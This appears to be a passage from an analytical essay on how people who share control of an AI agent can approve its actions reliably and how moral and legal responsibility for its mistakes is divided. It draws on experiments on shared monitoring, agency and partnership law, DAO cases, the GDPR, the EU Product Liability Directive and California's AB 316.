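The figures above assume independent mistakes. Suppose a release needs approval from both Ana and Chloe, and Chloe sees Ana's answer before giving her own. If Chloe simply copies a share *f* of Ana's approvals and judges the rest for herself, the chance that a bad release gets past both is

0.1 × (f + (1 − f) × 0.1).

If Chloe never copies Ana, the chance is 1%. If she copies half of Ana's approvals, it is 5.5%, and if she copies all of them, it is 10%, the same as with Ana alone. The record would show two approvals in each case.

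Copying does even more damage when there are three approvers. If two of three must approve and Chloe always copies Ana, then Ana's approval is enough, and 10% of bad requests get through instead of 2.8%. If all three must approve and the other two copy Ana, 10% get through instead of 0.1%, and the company still has to wait for all three.

Approvers can also make the same mistake without copying, because they usually rely on the same description of what the agent wants to do. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA uses as an example, explains complex commands in plain language before asking for approval. This helps people who can't read the command, but a wrong explanation would mislead all of them. Say 5% of bad requests look harmless to everyone because the description leaves out the essential fact, and the approvers judge the rest as before. Even if all three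 must approve, the share of bad requests that get through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1%.

Adding a fourth or fifth approver could never bring this below 5%. The company would do better to give people different evidence. Ana could look at the test results while Chloe tries the new version as her customer will see it.

Finally, people may put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. This matters less if their mistakes remain independent. Two approvers who each let through 30% of bad requests would together let through 9%, about the same as one careful approver. But if Ana lets through 30% because Chloe is also checking, and Chloe copies Ana's decisions, then 30% get through, far more than with one careful approver.

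Loafing may also get worse as a group grows. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, report a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person reduces individual reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. For example, suppose one person alone catches 90% of bad requests, and each extra person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Together, two people then catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6%, four catch 90.8% and five catch 83.2%. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, also argues that adding people can make a system less reliable, because they leave the work to one another.

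### Experiments on shared checking

In most experiments on how much people relax when they share responsibility, a pair succeeds if either person notices a fault. This matches a rule that both people must approve a request, since either can then stop a bad one.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, they monitored an automatic system and could check its decisions against the raw data. Some were solely responsible for monitoring, while others believed that the person next to them was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count. Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those in pairs checked 85 each. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

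The paper concludes that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. The data don't justify such a strong conclusion, because a real improvement from 112 to 125 could easily fail to reach statistical significance with so few participants. If both members of a pair had checked independently and as often as people did alone, they would have covered about 137 decisions. By that estimate, the pairs lost about half of their potential gain to loafing. People in pairs reported about as much motivation as people working alone, so they may not have realised that they were checking less.

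*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two further experiments that tested whether individual feedback would help. People who expected only a joint evaluation made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs of them did no better than one person. People who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs of them did better than one person. A company could therefore tell approvers that it will review a sample of each person's decisions.

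The person who approves an agent's work often sees it after a machine has already checked something. Ana, for example, sees Ben's release after it has passed automatic tests. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement in which 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. To track attention, the study blurred the images and had participants uncover them piece by piece with the mouse. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

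People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area and spent about the same time. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people with a robot partner inspected the boards less attentively. The evidence is modest, because it rests on five defects per person and the reported p-value (0.029) appears to come from a one-sided test.

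The robot still helped a great deal. It missed 5 of the 96 defects, and people then found all but about 1.7 of those. People working alone missed about 19 of the 96. If the people checking after the robot had stayed as alert as those working alone, fewer than one defect would have remained. Reduced attention took away some, but far from all, of the benefit of having two inspectors. An agent's tests may be much less reliable than this robot appeared to be, which would make Ana's attention matter more.

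The result also casts doubt on IMDA's suggestion to supervise approvers by measuring how long they take and how often they reject or change what an agent proposes. Quick answers and few rejections may mean that approvers are rubber-stamping, but the students who checked after the robot took as long as the others and still missed more. Few rejections may also just mean that the agent is good. Airports test screeners more directly by having the X-ray system insert fake images of weapons among the real bags. A company could do the same by occasionally sending its approvers a harmless request that they ought to refuse.

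Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, found stronger evidence for pairs. In two experiments, with 60 and 57 participants, people searched simulated breast X-rays for a hidden letter E. When the later inspector couldn't see the earlier one's marks, neither reduced their effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6. For an agent, that would mean refusing more good requests.

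In the other experiment, the later inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a partner who seemed very reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the earlier inspectors spent 8.9 seconds. But in the last quarter of the images, where the marks stopped, pairs still found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the results of people who had never worked together, so these figures can't show what happens when colleagues know each other's habits.

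These inspectors also had no other tasks, whereas the operators in the chemical plant had two. Someone who approves an agent's requests between meetings is more like the operators. In earlier experiments that Cymek reviews, busy people checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when those results were hidden. A company that wants two independent judgements should therefore hide Ana's answer from Chloe until Chloe has given hers. The evidence suggests that a second approver usually makes an agent safer, though often by less than the simple arithmetic implies.

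### Who is responsible for a failed release?

Suppose Ana approved Ben's release on Wednesday evening and it crashed during Chloe's demonstration. The fault was on a page that the automatic tests didn't cover. Ben can say that Ana approved the release, Ana can say that it had passed its tests, and the engineer who wrote the tests can say that she never ordered a release.

People who share control of an agent may each sincerely feel only slightly responsible for it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it can affect people's work before anything goes wrong. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study in which Alnuaimi and colleagues gave 140 people in 32 teams a brainstorming task on computers. Diffusion of responsibility partly explained why people loafed more in larger and more dispersed teams. But Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems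 influences on performance*, found that a backup can either strengthen or obscure accountability.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the moral side of this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to ask what each person contributed, what they knew or should have known, and whether they could have acted differently, rather than simply blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

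This works fairly well for the release. Ben is at fault if he knew his fix affected the page Chloe would show and didn't mention it. Ana is at fault if she saw Chloe's objection and didn't ask what the demonstration would include. Chloe objected in time, so she is hardly to blame. Many of these questions could be answered from a good delegation record. The problem is harder if fifty people have shaped the agent's standing instructions over a year and no one can reconstruct which sentence led to the release.

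A responsibility gap is more serious, because it would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine can't take the blame.

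Wednesday's release is not such a case, since the agent did what Ben asked and Ana approved. If nobody had approved the release, and the agent had inferred from months of messages that Ben wanted his fixes released whenever Ana didn't answer, perhaps nobody could have predicted that inference. But whoever let the agent release software without approval could have predicted that it would sometimes misjudge what people wanted, and could easily have required approval. I think that is enough to make this person responsible. If the company had tested the agent carefully, limited its powers and watched its work, nobody might deserve blame, but someone would still have to explain what happened and put it right.

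Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

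Whether Ana is in this position depends on what her approval involved. If she had both messages, the test results, enough time and the freedom to refuse, she made a real decision and should answer for it. If the agent sent her sixty requests that evening, each with a two-line summary, she approved something she had no chance to examine. In that case, also requiring Chloe's approval would only give the company another person to blame.

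Sharing control of an agent doesn't necessarily reduce each person's responsibility. The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected the idea that responsibility is like a bucket, with less left for others once someone has taken some. If two guards see a fire and each leaves it for the other to report, both are fully responsible for failing to report it. Similarly, Ana can be fully responsible for approving a release she knew was untested, and Ben for asking her to. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum, so the law needs rules for dividing it.

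This reply is right about people who knew enough and could have stopped the release, but it doesn't cover a colleague who gave Ben's message a thumbs-up without knowing about the demonstration. It also doesn't solve the problem found in the experiments, since people who are fully responsible for a check can still do it carelessly because somebody else is doing it too.

### One accountable owner

Many companies try to make sure someone is responsible by naming an accountable owner, one person who must answer for an agent however many people use it. Singapore launched a framework for governing AI agents in January, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains.

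IMDA's advice on allocating responsibility divides duties among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report problems. This helps people know their jobs, but it could also reproduce the problem of many hands, because a bad release might involve all four groups.

In a case study from the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore, a single owner remains accountable for the responsible use of a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. This "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate purpose and ensures that people oversee it properly. Risk specialists advise on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the system, and the employees who use it review and approve each draft. The case study gives no evidence that this division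 of work has reduced mistakes.

If Ana owned the release agent in this sense, she would have to decide before Wednesday who could approve a release, who would stand in for her at night and what the agent should do if nobody answered. She would also have to notice if its approvers were getting sixty requests an evening. When everyone shares these jobs, they may not get done. Chloe could also complain to Ana instead of having to work out which of several teams was at fault.

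The main objection is that Ana may be blamed for what other people ordered. Suppose Ben hides that his fix will take the customer's page offline, and Ana's deputy approves it while she is on holiday. If the company punishes Ana because her name is on the register, its policy has made her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. A sensible person would refuse to own any agent that colleagues can direct, or would forbid it from doing anything useful.

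The company can avoid this by separating responsibility for the arrangement from responsibility for an order. Ana should answer for giving Ben the power to request releases, and for whether she chose a competent deputy and acted on earlier warnings. Ben should answer for what he hid, and the deputy for how carefully he checked. As the owner, Ana might still have to explain the incident to the customer and organise the repair, even if she did nothing wrong.

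This is only fair if the owner has real power. Ana needs to be able to see the records, restrict what the agent can do, remove a user's access and stop the agent. She also needs enough time to do the job. If someone takes over from her, the company should give that person time to review the agent, and perhaps suspend its riskier actions until the review is finished.

Naming Ana as the owner could make others less careful. Ben, for example, might decide that safety is now her job. The 2018 experiments suggest that the company should also tell Ben and every approver that it will review their own decisions. Ana shouldn't be able to remove a required second approval by herself, because a dangerous release would then depend on one person's judgement again.

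## Who is liable for what a jointly directed agent does?

Someone who loses money because of a shared agent can't sue the agent, because it owns nothing and the law doesn't treat it as a person. Wherever the moral blame falls, a court can only make people or companies pay. Who has to pay depends largely on the relationship between the agent's users, who may be colleagues with one employer, independent firms, partners in a business or members of an online collective.

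### Whose act was it?

In law, an agent is a person who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and both must agree to this. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes this definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Software doesn't meet this definition. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it works as a go-between. The Restatement's commentary treats programs as tools of the people who use them.

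American law still lets such tools make contracts. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", although the program is not an agent in the legal sense. Under West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts these contracts if the law can attribute the program's action to the person the contract would bind. With a shared agent, it may be unclear who that person is.

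In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting covering this step. It is a template for national laws and has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it. The edition published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own.

Suppose three food companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, share a refrigerated warehouse and an AI agent that runs it. Alder set up the agent and controls its settings. Birch asks the agent to buy 1,000 crates for Birch's goods, and the agent orders 10,000.

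Article 7 of the Model Law gives priority to any procedure the buyer and the supplier agreed on. If they agreed that every order would carry the code of the firm that requested it, this order belongs to Birch. Without such an agreement, the law attributes the order to the person who used the system for that purpose. According to the guide, that is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties usually dealt with each other.

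The first two factors point to Alder and the next two to Birch. Birch probably has the stronger link, because it used the agent to buy these crates, and the guide says that attribution doesn't depend on who operates the system. But if the agent had restocked crates for all three firms without being asked, no firm would have a stronger link than the others. The article refers to "the person" who uses the system, and neither the article nor the guide's remarks on it explain what to do when several people have equally strong links. A court might treat all three firms as the buyer.

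Birch can't avoid attribution just because it didn't expect an order for 10,000 crates. Attribution makes the order Birch's, but other rules, such as those on mistakes in contracts, determine whether Birch has to pay. Countries can also adopt an optional article that would stop the supplier from relying on the order if Birch couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known that Birch didn't expect it.

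Rules on mistakes often depend on what a party knew. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would look for a party's state of mind in how its system was designed and put into operation, but left this to judges. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and believed. That approach is harder to apply to a shared agent. If an engineer at Alder wrote the ordering rules and a buyer at Birch typed the request, a court would first have to decide whose knowledge counts.

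### When coprincipals give conflicting orders

Agency law doesn't apply directly to software, but it draws on centuries of experience with people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recommends treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet through software engineering. Kolt also sees limits to the comparison, because employers control human agents with incentives, monitoring and legal penalties, which may not work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. The analogy is more useful for working out what the people behind a shared agent owe each other and outsiders.

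If Alder, Birch and Cedar had hired a human manager instead, they would be coprincipals under section 3.16 of the Restatement, which allows two or more persons to appoint the same agent for the same matter. If the manager bought crates within the authority that all three gave him, the purchase would bind all three.

The section doesn't say what he should do if Birch tells him to buy crates and Cedar tells him not to. Agents have a duty to follow their principals' lawful instructions, but here he can't follow both. An earlier version of *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the law professor Steven Schwarcz, who observes that agency law focuses more on an agent's duty to a given principal than on conflicts among principals.

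The general rules provide part of an answer. If the firms have agreed that Birch decides about supplies, the manager should follow Birch. If they haven't, his authority depends on what he can reasonably believe each firm wants when he acts. Once Cedar has objected, he can't reasonably believe that Cedar wants the crates, so he has no actual authority to buy them for Cedar. He may still be able to buy them for Alder and Birch if each authorised him to act for it separately. If the firms authorised only joint purchases, he should tell all three about the disagreement and wait, unless they have given him another way to resolve it.

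The same version of *Governing AI Agents* discusses getting every principal's consent, but describes this as impractical for an agent with thousands or millions of users. Three firms could easily ask one another for consent, but they won't have it once they disagree, so they need to agree beforehand on who decides.

The law does have a default for the reverse situation, in which one person appoints several agents. Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 18-C, §5-911. Coagents and successor agents* lets each act independently unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. That default does not justify concluding that each firm may direct a shared AI agent alone, because a person who appoints two coagents has chosen to trust both with her affairs, but Cedar may never have agreed to let Birch spend its money.

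### When an outsider may rely on one person's word

The crate supplier probably knows nothing about the dispute. Under the rule of apparent authority, the manager can commit Cedar without its actual consent if the supplier reasonably believes he has authority and that belief can be traced to something Cedar said or did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may sign contracts for the bar. Under the Restatement, her statement alone wouldn't be enough, and the bar must have contributed to the distributor's belief, for instance by making her its manager.

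The same rule applies to people who speak for one another. If Birch's buyer tells the supplier he is ordering for all three firms, but the other two have done nothing to suggest he may, he commits only Birch. But if Alder and Cedar have paid their shares of his last five orders without complaint, the supplier can probably rely on his word for the sixth. Cedar wouldn't change that by privately telling the shared agent to stop, because the supplier can't see the message.

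Cedar can also become liable by staying silent. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* covers a person who knows that others are mistaken and might act on the mistake, but doesn't take reasonable steps to correct them. If Cedar learns that the supplier thinks Birch speaks for everyone, it should write to the supplier as well as to Birch.

Secret limits don't help a hidden principal much either. Suppose Alder orders in its own name but is secretly buying for Cedar too, and Cedar has set a $5,000 limit. Cedar can't use that limit against the supplier if someone in the supplier's position would reasonably have assumed a larger one. Firms that share an agent often put such limits in its standing instructions, where outsiders never see them. The limits may still help Cedar recover money from Alder.

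### Partners

The firms would have clearer rules if they were partners. Under the Uniform Partnership Act, which most American states have adopted in some version, a majority of the partners can decide a disagreement in the ordinary course of business, but anything outside it needs the consent of all of them. Each partner has one vote by default, however much money it put in. Alder and Birch could therefore outvote Cedar on how many crates to buy, but they would need Cedar's consent to have the agent sell the warehouse. The partners can agree on other rules.

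This is a sensible default for a shared agent because it keeps everyday work moving and protects each partner against drastic changes. Someone still has to tell the agent which matters are ordinary. A new freezer might be an ordinary purchase for a large business but an extraordinary one for a small business, and Cedar has a reason to call anything it dislikes extraordinary.

Partnership also has a serious drawback, because each partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts. Any partner can generally commit the business to ordinary transactions, unless the other party knows that the partner lacks authority. A creditor usually has to try to collect from the partnership's property first, but can then claim the rest from any partner.

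People can become partners without meaning to, because the Act requires only that two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners. Owning property together doesn't by itself make people partners, even if they share profits from its use, so these firms wouldn't become partners just by sharing a warehouse or an agent. They might become partners if they used the warehouse and the agent to run a joint storage business and divided the profits.

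### Colleagues and independent firms

Ana, Ben and Chloe are employees, so if Wednesday's release destroys a customer's data because Ana or Ben was careless at work, their employer normally has to pay. This makes the customer's position simpler, because the customer doesn't have to establish which of the two was more careless. A court decision quoted in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Jury Instruction CACI 3700 Introduction to Vicarious Responsibility* explains the rule as a deliberate choice to make businesses bear, as a cost of operating, the losses that employees are sure to cause.

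This is vicarious liability, under which one person is liable for another's wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes it from negligent supervision, where the principal is liable for its own failure to train or supervise an agent. Software can't commit a wrong in law, so the employer is vicariously liable only if a person such as Ben made a mistake. If no employee did, the customer can argue that the company itself set up the agent carelessly or broke its contract.

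Companies have had little success arguing that their software is a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

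An employer may not be liable if an employee uses the agent for purely private purposes, such as reading a former partner's messages. Employers also aren't usually liable for independent contractors in the way they are for staff. If one of the four people in a channel is a contractor, a harmed customer may have to claim against two businesses, even though the agent followed all four people's instructions in the same way.

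Independent firms have no common employer, so each is liable for its own acts and those of its staff. How a loss is divided matters most in this case.

### Three firms and a loss of $100,000

Suppose Alder never tested how the agent would react to a faulty temperature sensor, Birch told the agent to save electricity at night, and Cedar ignored an alarm. The warehouse warms up, and a cheesemaker who rents space there loses stock worth $100,000. A court finds that all three firms caused this single loss and assigns 50% of the fault to Alder, 30% to Birch and 20% to Cedar.

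Under several liability, each firm owes the cheesemaker only its own share, which is $50,000 for Alder, $30,000 for Birch and $20,000 for Cedar. Under joint and several liability, the cheesemaker can demand the whole $100,000 from any of them. If he chooses Cedar, Cedar pays and then recovers $50,000 from Alder and $30,000 from Birch. Each firm ends up paying the same as under several liability, but Cedar has had to raise the full $100,000 and pursue the others for their shares.

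The two rules produce different results if Birch is bankrupt and pays nothing. Under several liability, the cheesemaker loses Birch's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, he can still get everything, and the question is how the other firms divide Birch's share. Without a special rule, it stays with whichever firm the cheesemaker happened to pursue. If the law reallocates the share in proportion to fault, the firms bear

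Alder: 100,000 × 50 / (50 + 20) ≈ 71,400

Cedar: 100,000 × 20 / (50 + 20) ≈ 28,600.

| | Alder bears | Birch bears | Cedar bears | Cheesemaker loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms can pay, under either rule | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Birch bankrupt, several liability | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Birch bankrupt, joint and several, Alder pays first, no reallocation | $80,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
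| Birch bankrupt, joint and several, Cedar pays first, no reallocation | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Birch bankrupt, joint and several, with reallocation | about $71,400 | $0 | about $28,600 | $0 |

American states use different versions of these rules. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault exceeds 50%, so even Alder would owe just its half. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as the cheese, but only several liability to pain and other non-economic harm. If the agent had injured a driver, causing $60,000 in medical costs and lost wages and $40,000 in pain, the driver could claim up to 60,000 + 0.2 × 40,000 = $68,000 from Cedar.

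Someone has to bear the risk that Birch can't pay, and the cheesemaker is least able to manage it. Alder and Cedar chose to share an agent with Birch, and they could have checked its finances or insisted that it take out insurance. The cheesemaker may not even have known that Birch could give the agent orders. I therefore think joint and several liability with reallocation is the best of these rules for firms that share an agent. It may seem unfair, though, that a firm with a fifth of the fault can face a bill for most of the loss, and the rule could discourage a small firm from sharing an agent with larger and riskier businesses.

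The percentages also depend on evidence of who asked for what. If no record shows that Birch asked for the electricity savings, Alder, which controls the settings, could end up with Birch's share of the blame.

### Online collectives

Members of an online collective may not know each other's names or finances. Many groups whose token holders vote on how to run software, as Botto's do, call themselves decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The leading American cases on DAOs concern financial software without an AI agent, but they address what people risk when they direct a shared system by voting.

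The first began in September 2022, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator, sued Ooki DAO for offering illegal trading in cryptocurrency. A company called bZeroX had built the trading software and then handed control to token holders. The CFTC delivered its lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick, of the federal court for Northern California, accepted this method of delivery and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, meaning a group with a common purpose but no registered company. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 he entered a default judgment ordering it to pay a $643,542 penalty and shut down its website.

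The judgment was against the DAO and did not require any individual voter to pay. The CFTC had argued, in a separate settlement with bZeroX and its two founders, that anyone who voted with the tokens became a member and was personally liable. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented. She objected to defining membership by who had voted, partly because that definition would discourage people from taking part in governance.

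*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* came from the same project. A hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million in cryptocurrency, and users who had lost money sued for negligence. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns, in Southern California, found it plausible that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, because their tokens gave them a say in governance and a possible share of the profits. The claim could therefore continue against founders and investors who allegedly held tokens. The ruling didn't establish that anyone was a partner, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

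*Samuels v. Lido DAO* had a similar result at the same stage. Lido lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels, who lost money on Lido's tokens, claimed that their sale had broken securities law. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed his claims to proceed against the DAO as a general partnership and against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, as alleged partners. He dismissed a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't adequately allege that it had taken a meaningful part in running Lido.

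None of these three rulings followed a trial, so they are weak evidence of how a fully contested case would end. They do suggest that calling a group decentralised won't protect it, and that taking an active part in decisions increases a member's risk of liability. This gives members a reason not to take part, since a token holder who votes against a reckless proposal may look more like a partner than one who ignores it.

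Botto's voters receive part of the project's revenue and decide what it sells, which resembles what the plaintiffs alleged in *Sarcuni*. A court would also have to consider what legal entities stand between the voters and the sales. A group can protect its members by registering. Since July 2024, for example, Wyoming has offered a form of non-profit association designed for DAOs. Members of such an association aren't liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. But a group that pays its voters from its profits might not qualify.

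### Joint controllers in Europe

European law has a well-developed rule for shared decisions about personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. If two or more organisations decide this together, Article 26 makes them joint controllers. They must divide their duties in an arrangement and tell the people whose data they process its main points. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the arrangement says.

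Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how little an organisation has to do to count as a joint controller. Both applied the GDPR's predecessor, which defined controllers the same way. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page and could choose criteria for statistics about the page's visitors. The court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook, even though it received only anonymous statistics. But the court added that joint controllers don't necessarily bear equal responsibility.

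In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards, because the shop had no part in deciding that.

Suppose the warehouse agent keeps records on delivery drivers. Alder and Birch decide together to have it rank the drivers by punctuality, while Cedar uses it only to check its own stock. Alder and Birch, but not Cedar, are probably joint controllers of the rankings. If Birch alone then tells the agent to sell the rankings to an insurer, *Fashion ID* suggests that Alder isn't a controller for the sale unless Alder also helped decide on it.

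If a joint controller's unlawful processing harms a driver, Article 82 can make each controller responsible for the damage liable for all of it. Whoever pays can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Alder would therefore be in much the same position as under joint and several liability. Ana, Ben and Chloe would not normally be joint controllers, because they decide about data on behalf of their employer, which is the controller.

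The EU's AI Act treats employees similarly. Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Ana's company would be the deployer of the agent its employees use. Alder, Birch and Cedar could each be deployers of the same agent. But the Act has no equivalent of Article 26 of the GDPR requiring several deployers to divide their duties, and it gives the cheesemaker no claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

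### Claims against the maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some people who are harmed. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. If a defective agent injures a visitor to the warehouse, the visitor can claim against the agent's maker without proving that the maker was careless. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of private data, but it excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the cheesemaker can't use it to claim for his stock.

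Alder, Birch and Cedar aren't liable under the directive just for using the agent. But a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Ordinary instructions probably don't count as a substantial modification, since the maker expects customers to give them. Connecting a scheduling agent to a forklift might count, if it created a danger the maker hadn't planned for.

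Sharing an agent doesn't weaken a visitor's claim against the maker. If a defect and a careless order from Birch together cause the injury, the maker can't pay the visitor less under the directive because Birch contributed to the injury. If two businesses are liable under the directive for the same damage, such as the makers of the agent and of the forklift, they are jointly and severally liable. The maker may try to recover part of what it pays from Birch under national law.

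EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025. A person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until the country has written it into law, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Products sold before the deadline stay under the old rules from 1985. If a firm bought an agent before the deadline and the maker has updated it many times, the parties could dispute whether an update turned it into a new product.

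### California's AB 316 and recent cases

California has taken a more limited step. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's federation of labour unions supported the bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

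AB 316 removes the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it, and they can present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the warehouse were in California, Alder couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent had decided by itself how to reconcile Birch's order to save electricity with the need to keep the cheese cold. Alder could still argue that Birch should never have given that order.

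The question of liability also extends to businesses that never instructed the agent. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on American agency law, argues that the traditional model of one principal and one agent doesn't fit AI, because an agent's behaviour depends on those who train the model, host it, build applications with it and use it. The cheesemaker could sue several of them. If each blamed the others, a court would have to divide the fault among companies that had very different kinds of influence over the agent.

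Neither AB 316 nor the UNCITRAL Model Law has a rule for several people who direct one agent. *Mobley v. Workday*, a much-discussed case involving many users, doesn't provide one either. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's hiring software, which many employers use, unlawfully screened him out of more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent is the company, not its software, so the ruling fits the traditional definition of an agent. In May 2025 she allowed his age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40, without deciding whether Workday had discriminated. Each employer used the software for its own vacancies, so the court didn't have to consider what happens when two employers give it conflicting orders.

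Firms that share an agent can settle some of this by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a European Law Institute draft of standard terms for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts. The institute had not approved the May version. Alder, Birch and Cedar could agree on who may order what, how they will divide a loss and how much insurance each must carry. Their agreement can't reduce what they owe the cheesemaker, because he isn't a party to it. If Birch goes bankrupt, its promise to reimburse Cedar may be worth very little, but its insurer could still pay.
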